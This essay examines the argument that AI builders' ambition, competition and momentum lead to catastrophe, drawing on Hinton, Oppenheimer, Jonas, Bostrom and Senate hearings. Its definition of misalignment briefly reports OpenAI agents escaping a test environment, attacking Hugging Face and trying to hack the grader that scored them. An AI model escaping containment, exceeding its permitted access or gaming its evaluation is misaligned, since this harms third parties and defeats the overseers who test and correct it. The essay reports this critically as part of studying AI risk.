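# Unchecked ambition and AI catastrophe: the argument that whatever can be built will be built, whatever the cost

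## The argument and its four premises

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks, mathematical models that work roughly like the brain, laid the groundwork for the AI systems that millions of people now use. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. When people asked why he worked on technology that might be dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the American atomic bomb project, saying that if work looks "technically sweet", you get on with it. The San Juan Daily Star reported that he had stopped giving that answer by 2023. Prakash recounted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023) that Hinton still consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. He also thought that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether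 they could control it.

Hinton's old answer belongs to a larger argument about where AI development leads. Ambitious people who hold that whatever can be built should be built, with rivals close behind them and a technology that gathers momentum, will set aside moral limits and so bring about a catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. The people who build AI act on the principle that what can be built should be built.
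2. Nothing outside them reliably stops them.
3. Competition and momentum override the moral constraints that they hold.
4. AI built in this way leads to catastrophe.

If all four premises are true and stay true, AI development ends in catastrophe. Each premise rules out one way of avoiding it. Builders might decide that a thing is better left unbuilt. A government or a court might stop them. They might stop themselves because they think it wrong to go on. Or the system they finish in a hurry might turn out to be harmless. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that at least one of these remains possible, and each calls for different evidence. What builders believe is a question about their motives. Evidence on the power of outside limits comes from law and history, evidence on how competition affects conscience comes from economics and psychology, and evidence on how hurriedly built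 AI behaves comes largely from engineering.

The principle in premise 1 is called the technological imperative. People also use that name for the prediction that whatever can be built *will* be built, which someone can believe without accepting the principle. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes a "collective fatalism in the industry", by which he means the belief that if a technology is possible, someone will sooner or later invent it. Hinton's excuse depends only on that belief, since someone can expect a rival to produce the technology without thinking that it *ought* to exist.

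In premise 3, momentum is the tendency of a large technical system to become harder to redirect as money, careers and institutions come to depend on it. Martin illustrates this with spending on AI infrastructure and equipment, which forecasters expect to reach as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. At that level, a decision by a few companies to slow down would probably affect the whole US economy.

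The argument's strength depends on the words "reliably" and "leads to". A strict reading makes catastrophe certain, while a looser one makes it likely enough to worry about, which is easier to defend. Neither reading treats the danger as a matter of luck. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to people who imagine AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds of disaster. He holds that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. Someone who accepts the four premises can agree with him, because the first three are about choices. The disagreement is over which choices people will make.

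### The basic terms

In this argument, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a terrorist attack with a deadly pathogen that AI helped to create. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most capable AI models, sets a much lower threshold. It applies the term "catastrophic risk" to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

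A catastrophe could also happen gradually. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work), describes how this could occur even if each AI system does what its users want. Competition and failures of coordination could lead people to rely on AI systems more and more, until society's institutions no longer respond to human feedback and control.

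A moral constraint is a limit that a person or an organisation accepts on what they may do, even when crossing it would benefit them. A company that drops a product because customers dislike it is acting in its own interest and needs no such constraint. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, stated a moral constraint in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. In the same document, the company called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Premise 3 is a prediction about whether the wish to build or the limit on building will give way under pressure.

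A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, as OpenAI does. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's law instead covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, and it puts developers with annual revenue above $500 million in a separate class of large frontier developers. Because the legal threshold is fixed while the most capable models keep improving, a company could stay above it for years after falling behind its rivals.

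A race is a contest in which finishing first brings a large reward and being careful takes time. If care took no time, a team could be careful and still win. In 2023, Hinton gave the example of web search. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which threatened Google's main business, and Google hurried to deploy the same kind of technology. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines an "unsafe development race" as one in which two teams compete for the wealth or power that a successful AI system would bring, and the competition gives each a motive to take risks that society would consider irresponsible. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), developers who race are less able to act cautiously, to do the research that would keep AI systems to their intended purposes, or to notice signs of danger.

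Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, for example, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets and that they also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable group could have caused a catastrophe. Misuse is a separate problem in which the AI does what its user wants, and the user wants something harmful. Martin mentions an Anthropic report on users who sought help from its model Claude with research that could aid in building biological weapons.

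Ambition is the wish to achieve something great, and the argument doesn't imply that it is bad in itself. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Most people would probably approve of this very large ambition.

Ambition is unchecked when no inner limit, such as a moral constraint, and no outer limit stops it. Outer limits include laws, treaties, and investors who refuse to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* gives an extreme fictional example from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country that bans all machines and makes trying to build one a capital crime, for fear that steady improvement would produce a race of machines that replaces humankind. An inventor in Erewhon might have the same ambition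 and as few scruples as an inventor in London, but would still face a check that the Londoner does not.

The phrase "unchecked ambition" therefore describes both a person's character and what their surroundings allow. Premise 2 is that external limits are missing or too weak to rely on. Premise 3 is that the limits builders set for themselves also fail, even when they hold them sincerely.

### Where the fault would lie

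People who make this argument often add that if AI causes a catastrophe, the fault will lie in human character and not in the technology. This is one of three possible explanations. The character explanation is that a catastrophe would come mainly from the vices of those who build and command AI, such as greed, vanity or recklessness. The structural explanation is that it would come mainly from incentives that would push most people to act the same way. The technology explanation is that it would come mainly from properties of AI that even well-meaning builders would face.

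The four premises do not settle which of these explanations is right, because they describe only the actual history, which is the same under all three. Suppose that a catastrophe has happened and that every premise was true. Now imagine that unusually honest and courageous builders had faced the same rivals, rewards and technology. If they would have avoided the disaster, the character explanation is correct. If they would have given in to the same pressure, and only different rules or rewards would have prevented the disaster, that favours the structural explanation. If good people under good rules would still have lost control of what they built, because nobody knew how to make such a system safe, the trouble lies in the technology.

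The premises leave several questions open. Premise 1 attributes a principle to the builders but doesn't explain why they hold it, and a person might act on it out of greed or a wish to cure disease. In premise 3, moral constraints give way, which may happen because the people are weak or because the pressure would overcome nearly anyone. Premise 4 covers only AI built in a particular way, not what would happen if more patient people built the same thing.

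Defenders of the further claim therefore need at least one more premise, which is that people of better character, in the same position and with the same technology, would have avoided the catastrophe. They also need to address a third possible cause, incentives, which the contrast "character and not technology" leaves out. Even if technology was not the main cause, incentives might be to blame rather than character. Philosophers have proposed other causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many critics of technology do not name technology itself as the principal cause of its bad effects. Martin Heidegger thought its grip on modern society was a symptom of a mistaken attitude towards Being that had been growing for almost 25 centuries, an explanation that does not blame the character of individual engineers.

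The explanations can also combine, which is why each contains the word "mainly". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists four sources of danger: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks, and rogue AIs, meaning systems that escape reliable control. Malicious use fits the character explanation fairly well, races fit the structural one, and rogue AIs fit the technology one. Organisational risks, such as poor safety practice inside a company, are harder to place, because the cause may be a negligent manager or a deadline that any manager in that post would have had to meet.

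People who write about AI risk rarely keep to one explanation either. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, predicts that AI "will test who we are as a species", which is close to the language of character, but he also doubts whether "our social, political, and technological systems" are mature enough for such power. By November he was emphasizing choices, though he also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real". One critic, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that builders' mistakes can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he does not accept that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough as AI advances towards superintelligence. If he is right, the kind of good conduct Amodei describes would still leave a serious danger.

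What anyone should do about the danger depends on the explanation. If character is the main cause, it matters most who runs the companies and how those leaders are chosen. If the main causes are structural, the rules and rewards need to change. If the technology is the main cause, even trustworthy developers in a well-regulated industry may have to wait until they know how to control what they are building.

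### The developers and the public debate in late 2026

Martin counts four companies at the top of the field: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and within a day leaders at the other three had agreed with him. Martin attributes the wider alarm to the Hugging Face attack, more tangible evidence of misuse, and the gradual effect of repeated warnings and everyday experience with AI. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) until at least January, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down brings a competitive disadvantage. Large sums are at stake. On 19 November Anthropic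 had listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 percent thought that AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. A later survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that a third of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

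## The principle that whatever can be built should be built

The slogan "if it can be done, it must be done" can be read in three ways. The moral reading is the principle itself, that we ought to build whatever we can. The predictive reading is only that someone will build it. The psychological reading is that individuals find it hard to leave a problem alone once they can see how to solve it.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. A doctor might believe that the world ought to have a vaccine against a disease that mainly affects poor people, but expect nobody to pay for it. An engineer who can't stop working on a puzzle may not think that solving it matters.

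The word "must" makes the readings easy to confuse, because English speakers use it both for duties ("you must keep your promises") and for things that nobody can prevent ("everyone must die"). *If it can be done, it must be done* (McLuhan's New Sciences, 2019) reproduces part of a speech about the American and Soviet space programmes that the Canadian philosopher George Grant gave in Toronto in October 1965. One leader of the American programme had said that since we cannot change the environment of space, we will have to change man, and produce beings with organs half of flesh and half electronic. Grant summed up the attitude behind this as the view that if something can be done, "it must be done and it surely will be done". His summary moves from what is feasible to what sounds like a duty, and then to a forecast. Grant was attacking this attitude, and complained that nobody asked any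 longer whether technology served human good.

The media theorist Marshall McLuhan also criticized this principle, describing in 1974 a "technological imperative" that leads people to introduce every new means regardless of the consequences. But when the journalist Bill Moyers cited him five years earlier, during ABC News's coverage of the 1969 Moon landing, he presented the idea as a forecast that if something can be done, it will be done. The difference matters because an imperative, unlike a forecast, is something people can refuse to obey.

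*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described the development of AI as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal noted that some experts wanted a pause in development and answered, "I don't think it's going to happen." He didn't address whether a pause would be a good idea, though he and his colleagues could help bring one about. The study suggests that a belief in inevitability makes legislating easier, because legislators can then ignore problems that would otherwise demand difficult policy.

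### Early statements

In 1967 Hasan Ozbekhan, a Turkish American planner and systems scientist, wrote an essay for the System Development Corporation in California called *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. The subtitle states the principle in its moral form, but he did not mean it as advice. According to the abstract in a later printing, the title is "almost a riddle", and the essay's subject is normative planning, in which planners decide what is worth aiming at before they assess what is feasible. A year later, in *The Revolution of Hope*, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm quoted Ozbekhan's complaint that feasibility, which ought to be a matter of strategy, had been turning into a norm, so that people treated whatever they could do as something they had to do.

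Dennis Gabor, the physicist who won the 1971 Nobel Prize for inventing holography, is a more doubtful source. Writers in French often credit him with "Gabor's law", that whatever is technically feasible will be done, whether people judge it good or bad. That wording is hard to trace to anything he published, and it fits poorly with what he is known to have written. In a passage from his book *Inventing the Future*, quoted in the blog post *Invent the Future* (2019), he writes "We are still the masters of our fate" and argues that rational thinking can only map out what is probable. By 1970 he thought the most urgent task of technology was to repair "the evils and damages by technology of yesterday", a line that Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes* takes from his book *Innovations*. If Gabor did formulate the law, he probably meant it as a warning about a habit people could break.

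McLuhan's New Sciences cites an approving version of the principle from a 1977 essay by the historian Charles Gillispie, who attributed to Galileo and his predecessors the belief that "if a problem can be solved, it should be solved", and that if something can be done it should be done. The first half is attractive because it is hard to object to curiosity, but solving a problem is different from doing what the solution makes possible. For example, a physicist can work out how large an explosion a bomb design would produce without building the bomb.

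### What Oppenheimer was speaking of

Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet work, which Hinton used to paraphrase, is the best-known expression of the psychological reading. The transcript that Polenberg (2002) edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* shows that Oppenheimer was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb, and about advice that he and his colleagues might have given but did not. People usually take the remark to be about the atomic bomb, as the newsletter NextDraft's *Sweet Surrender* did when it reported Hinton's departure from Google.

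Oppenheimer made the remark in April 1954, at a hearing on whether he was a security risk. His critics accused him of obstructing work on the hydrogen bomb. He had chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, and in October 1949 the committee had recommended against developing the weapon. Oppenheimer and the rest of the majority wrote that the United States could set an example by accepting "some limitations on the totality of war". A minority went further and said that beginning to develop the weapon would be wrong on fundamental ethical principles. Oppenheimer told the hearing that the members had objected because they "did not like the weapon", not because they thought it impossible to make.

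The design the committee considered in 1949 was a poor one, however. Oppenheimer called that year's programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, and he said this had made it possible to argue that you did not want the weapon even if you could have it. By 1951 Edward Teller and others had found a far better design. Considering how the committee would have responded to that design in 1949, Oppenheimer said that when you see something technically sweet, "you go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He could not imagine that the committee's report would have had the same tone. He added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making. The popular version therefore has some basis, but it leaves out his contrast between the clumsy design, which had left room for moral objections,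 and the elegant one, which had not.

Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, suggested to Oppenheimer that his worries must have grown as the weapon became more feasible. Oppenheimer replied that this was "the opposite of true". Once he saw how to build the bomb, it was clear to him "that one had to at least make the thing". Gordon Dean, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a similar account of a two-day meeting at Princeton in June 1951, where Teller presented the new approach. Dean said that everyone left enthusiastic and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Within four days Dean had committed the commission to a new plant, although its budget had no money for one. Oppenheimer recalled that his committee never again mentioned the moral and political issues in its reports on the programme.

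This is good evidence that an elegant solution can push moral questions aside, though it does not isolate the effect. President Truman had ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, so an advisory committee had less reason to reopen the question by 1951. Oppenheimer had also come to believe that it had been "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of Soviet hands, and fear of a rival may have changed his mind as much as the beauty of the design. Because he was defending himself against the charge of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, he also had every reason to stress how keen he had become. He was describing how scientists behave, without claiming that they were right to behave that way.

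### Why "can" does not imply "ought"

Ozbekhan's subtitle reverses "ought implies can", a formula that philosophers usually credit to Immanuel Kant. Kant's idea is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It does not follow that anyone who can do something ought to do it.

Read literally, the reversed formula also leads to a contradiction. A laboratory that can build a system can normally also refrain from building it. If "can" implied "ought", the laboratory would have a duty to build the system and a duty not to build it, and it cannot do both. Limiting the principle to acts of building leaves a similar problem. A company with enough computing power to train either of two models, but not both, would have a duty to train each of them, yet by Kant's formula it cannot have a duty to train both.

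The inference lacks a premise about what is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that, in engineering, knowledge of how a device works is purely descriptive. It becomes part of an argument for doing something only when someone has a goal that the device could serve, and that goal has to come from somewhere other than the device.

The Catholic Church applied this point to medicine in the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin* (1987), known as *Donum vitae*. Responding to in vitro fertilisation and related techniques, the instruction held that "what is technically possible is not for that very reason morally admissible". This goes further than rejecting Ozbekhan's formula, because it denies that being able to do something makes it even *permissible*. The instruction does not reject technology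 as such. It says that such interventions should not be rejected merely because they are artificial, but also that guidance cannot come from "mere technical efficiency". The Church's objections to particular techniques rest on further beliefs about embryos and procreation, and a reader can reject those beliefs while still accepting that technical possibility does not make something morally admissible.

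The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas resisted the imperative for a different reason. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that older moral rules dealt with acts whose effects were close at hand, whereas modern technology can affect the whole human future. He proposed a new rule, that we should act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. In his view, people may gamble with their own lives, and sometimes with other people's interests, but nobody may risk the existence of humanity, however large the possible gain. When forecasts about dangers of that size conflict, he would give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

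Jonas also saw why the rule would be hard to follow. In a 1982 essay, he compared technology to breathing, which people have to do, rather than speaking, which they can choose not to do. He thought technology had become this way because a society soon comes to depend on using what it has learned to make. If he was right, the time to ask whether to build something is before many people rely on it.

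### The case for a duty to build

Being able to build something does not by itself create a duty to build it, but a more modest principle might be true. If we can build something that would do enormous good, we have a strong reason to build it, and each year of delay deprives people of that good. Amodei's remark about his father's death appeals to this kind of reason.

The largest estimate of what is lost by delaying technology comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars are burning energy that could support people if humanity had the technology to settle other parts of the universe. Counting only biological humans, Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, loses the potential for about a hundred trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be far higher.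 Someone who wants to maximize total happiness, and who cares equally about people who do not yet exist, seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that the utilitarian in his example should put safety far ahead of speed. If a settled universe would last a billion years, a delay of ten years loses a hundred-millionth of its value, while extinction loses all of it. The expected value is proportional to *p*(*T* − *d*), where *p* is the chance that humanity survives to settle the universe, *T* is how long that future would last and *d* is the delay. A delay that raises *p* by one percentage point is therefore worth accepting as long as it is shorter than about one percent of *T*, or ten million years. Bostrom gave the same figure, writing that a single percentage point less risk would justify a delay of over ten million years.

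The result assumes that the delay reduces the risk, since ten years in which nobody learns how to make AI safer would be a pure loss. It also assumes that people who might exist in the future count as much as people alive now. Bostrom acknowledged that speed matters more to someone who cares only about existing people, because many of them will die before a late technology arrives. About 60 million people die each year, a little under one percent of the world's population. If advanced AI would save all of them as soon as it arrived, a very generous assumption, a year's delay would benefit people now alive only if it cut the risk of extinction by roughly three quarters of a percentage point. That condition is demanding but not absurd for a technology whose own developers take catastrophe seriously, and it becomes easier to meet if AI would cure people slowly.

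The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder". He argues that technology has repeatedly solved people's problems, including those created by earlier technology. He lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress because, he says, it would have stopped nearly every advance since people first used fire.

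The word "murder" is hard to defend, because a murderer intends to kill and a cautious regulator does not. The deaths would still be real, and Andreessen is right that opponents of a technology often count only the harm it might do. But he makes the opposite mistake here, counting the people AI might save and leaving out those it might kill. Even if there is a duty to develop AI for medicine, that would not by itself imply a duty to build superintelligence, unless the cures depended on it.

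*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on whether high intelligence is good for a species in the long run, takes the precautionary side and argues that building new kinds of general intelligence needs more justification than "we can, therefore we should". Drawing on Jonas, it would require proponents of artificial general intelligence to show that the risks are manageable, instead of requiring opponents to show that they are not. The paper says this does not amount to a prohibition.

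Andreessen could answer that precaution applies to delay as well, since a patient who dies waiting for a cure has also suffered an irreversible harm. This defeats any version of the precautionary principle that forbids every serious risk. It is a weaker objection to Jonas's version, which concerns only the survival of humanity, because humanity could still build AI after a five-year delay but may not be able to recover from losing control of it.

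### Who holds the principle

Almost everyone who has stated the technological imperative, the principle that what can be built should be built, was attacking it. Grant, McLuhan and Ozbekhan attributed it to other people or to society at large, and Gillispie attributed it to Galileo and those before him. A critic could therefore object to premise 1 of the argument, that the people who build AI act on this principle, because hardly anyone holds it.

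The public statements of frontier developers support the objection. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and two months later OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Both statements are incompatible with the unqualified principle.

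Accelerationists, who want technology to develop faster, come closer to this principle, but even they usually give reasons beyond feasibility. Andreessen, for example, argues that AI would save lives. In 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, published an essay, *The future of AI is already written*. It argues that AI agents able to replace human workers will inevitably arrive because they will be so useful, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them. This prediction would be equally true if full automation were a disaster. The recommendation to speed up automation depends on a further claim, that its benefits will probably far outweigh its downsides, and a critic who accepts the prediction can still dispute that claim.

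So premise 1 is false if it means that AI's builders consciously believe that feasibility is enough. It is more plausible that many builders seem to treat being able to make something powerful and useful as sufficient reason to go ahead unless someone shows that they should stop. They can do this without ever having formulated a principle. That leaves a real disagreement with *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* about who has the burden of proof.

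The way AI research is organised also favours building. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long study of large AI models that developers adapt to many uses, argues that technologists can choose when not to build, and that they should reconsider a project that might do more harm than good or provide no benefit. It rejects the idea that technology is like gravity, "an external force that acts upon us". But it also observes that AI research has less developed arrangements for such decisions than medicine does. Medical researchers generally need an ethics committee's approval before they experiment on people. Where no approval is required, a project can go ahead simply because nobody asked whether it should.

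OpenAI can call it imperative to build smarter AI and also promise never to give up human control, as long as it expects to find a way to do both. The two commitments conflict only if that expectation fails, and the company itself will judge whether it has failed unless someone outside the company has the power to decide. We can tell from what developers publish which principle they are willing to defend, but this is weaker evidence of which one they would act on when a system was nearly finished and the warning signs were unclear.

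Hinton's view of his past fits the weaker version of premise 1 better than it fits the slogan. In May 2023 he said that a part of him regretted his life's work. At a press conference in Stockholm in December 2024, shortly before receiving the Nobel Prize in physics, he said he had no *guilty* regret, which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes him as saying, "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again." He also wished he had thought about safety earlier, because superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected.

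These statements are consistent. For most of his career Hinton thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, so he was not ignoring a moral limit that he recognised. He had a fascinating problem and, as he saw it, little reason to ask where the solution would lead. Someone in that position can create something dangerous without believing that whatever can be built should be built. But this defence covers only people who did not see the danger. A developer who starts work on a more capable model in 2026 cannot use it, because Hinton and others have been warning the public for years.

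## Whether a technology can be stopped: inevitability and cases of restraint

Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done his work if he had not, assumes that a technology will appear whatever anyone decides. The same assumption supports premise 2 of the argument, that nothing outside the builders reliably stops them, because a law can do little about a technology that will appear anyway. Historians use the term technological determinism for the broad view that technology follows its own course and societies have to adapt to it. Writers who lean towards this view disagree about how fixed the course is.

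### Ellul, Hughes and Bostrom

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described technology as self-directing in a 1954 book, published in English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether in an office, an army or a factory. Ellul argued that once someone has measured which of two methods works better, nobody really chooses between them, because whoever keeps the worse one loses to those who switch. New methods also create problems that call for more methods, as cars created a need for traffic lights and crash barriers, so the system grows without anyone planning it. Ellul quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the atomic bomb: "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

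This account takes people's goals for granted. A method is efficient only for some purpose, and a country that does not want to destroy cities has no use for the most efficient way to destroy them. Ellul himself allowed for refusal, writing in a foreword for American readers that the forces he described would become inevitable only if people gave up their responsibility for values.

Thomas Hughes, an American historian, made a more limited claim, which he called technological momentum. In a 1969 article he traced it through the German chemical industry. Engineers at the company BASF had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, and demand for explosives in the First World War led the company to build enormous plants. After the war, it still had the plants and a staff of specialists who needed new work. They used the same methods to make methanol, and then to make petrol from coal. The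 petrol cost far more than imported oil, and in 1933 the new Nazi government signed an agreement with IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, guaranteeing a price for it. Nobody at BASF had planned this in 1913, but at each step the existing plants and skills made one option more attractive than the others.

Hughes argued that society shapes a technical system while it is young, and is shaped by it once the system is large. He thought this momentum could be resisted. American car makers had invested heavily in large cars, yet they changed course after the 1973 oil embargo and new federal rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that people have by far the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technique, before equipment, investment and habit fix their early decisions.

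Nick Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture in his essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that humanity will, in the very long run, obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. He argues that better instruments and general understanding keep making even neglected research easier, until a tiny effort is enough to complete it.

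The condition refers to science and technology in general. If the world banned one line of research and continued all others, the conjecture implies that somebody would still develop the banned capability, perhaps by another route. For that to happen, the ban would have to fail at some point, and Bostrom accepted that the conjecture might be false. The conjecture also sets no date. He thought people could change the *order* in which technologies arrive, and he recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, a policy known as differential technological development.

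### The Mechanize essay and its critics

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the start-up Mechanize, go further than Bostrom. In *The future of AI is already written*, they claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose now. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

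Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, reportedly within weeks of each other. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and a state bureaucracy before they had any contact. They see the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

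Simultaneous invention is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Hall had taken up another subject, aluminium would have become cheap at about the same time. Simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence that a society could not have prevented the invention, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. The examples also include only technologies that people did invent, so they cannot include one that several people thought of and all decided not to pursue.

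Barnett and colleagues make a narrower claim when they discuss attempts to stop a technology. They grant that governments have held back nuclear power, but explain that coal, oil and gas could replace it. They say the real test is a technology that has no substitute and offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, such as nuclear weapons, and that efforts to prevent the development of such a technology will fail. They cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century, which smugglers defeated, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. Human cloning, they write, "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but they point out that it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

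Luke Drago criticizes this narrowing in *Technocalvinism*, an essay named after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company whose goal is for AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He objects that the thesis has become unfalsifiable. If a technology arrives, supporters of the thesis can say that it offered a decisive advantage, and if it does not, they can say that the advantage must have been too small. This is a serious problem for the thesis as written in the essay he criticizes, though not for every version of it. One can avoid the problem by judging how valuable a technology seemed to people before anyone knew whether it would be built, and then checking whether it was.

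Drago's historical examples are uneven. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of draught animals, but he answers that they could have used handcarts. This shows that a society can leave a useful idea unused for centuries. But the Spanish eventually brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so the example does not refute the weaker claim that every useful technology arrives eventually. Renewable energy supports his case better. Because people had seen the harm that fossil fuels did, governments subsidised renewables for decades before they could compete, and so created a substitute that had been missing. If he is right about this, societies can partly choose whether a technology has a substitute.

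He also finds it odd that people who believe full automation is inevitable need to recruit engineers to bring it about, much as Marx wrote a pamphlet to start a revolution he thought was certain to happen. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Barnett and colleagues treat only the arrival of automation as fixed, not its date.

### How the belief can help to make itself true

A forecast about technology can change what people do. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the current belief that AI is inevitable to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological "singularity" was certain to come, after which machines cleverer than people would transform human life. Ten years later he added, as a further reason to expect it, that the gains from building such machines would be so great that people would stop at nothing to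 be first.

Fisher and Severini argue that this reason is self-reinforcing. A company that expects someone to build artificial general intelligence soon has little to gain by holding back and may lose the advantage of arriving first, so it invests. Its rivals see the investment, take it as a sign that the technology is close, and invest as well. They conclude that if such AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Their study examines arguments and does not measure how much investment comes from this belief rather than from ordinary hope of profit. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with an earlier warning from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does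 "has real consequences".

Rachel Leach found the belief that AI is unstoppable among legislators in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, her study of six US Senate hearings. At the first hearing, Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and NVIDIA's witness used the same image at the third. Sam Altman of OpenAI offered the senators two possibilities, neither of which was building less: releasing AI gradually so that society could get used to it, or building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Senator Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, though he also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Yet Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both testified, had signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause. Leach points to a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which presented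 AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it.

One researcher's reading of 15 hours of testimony can show that senators and industry witnesses described AI in the same terms, but not who took the terms from whom, or whether the terms affected how the senators acted. When Blumenthal predicted that there would be no pause, he may have been accurately reporting that Congress lacked the votes for one, without making any claim about whether technology can be stopped.

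### "Eventually" and "now, in this way"

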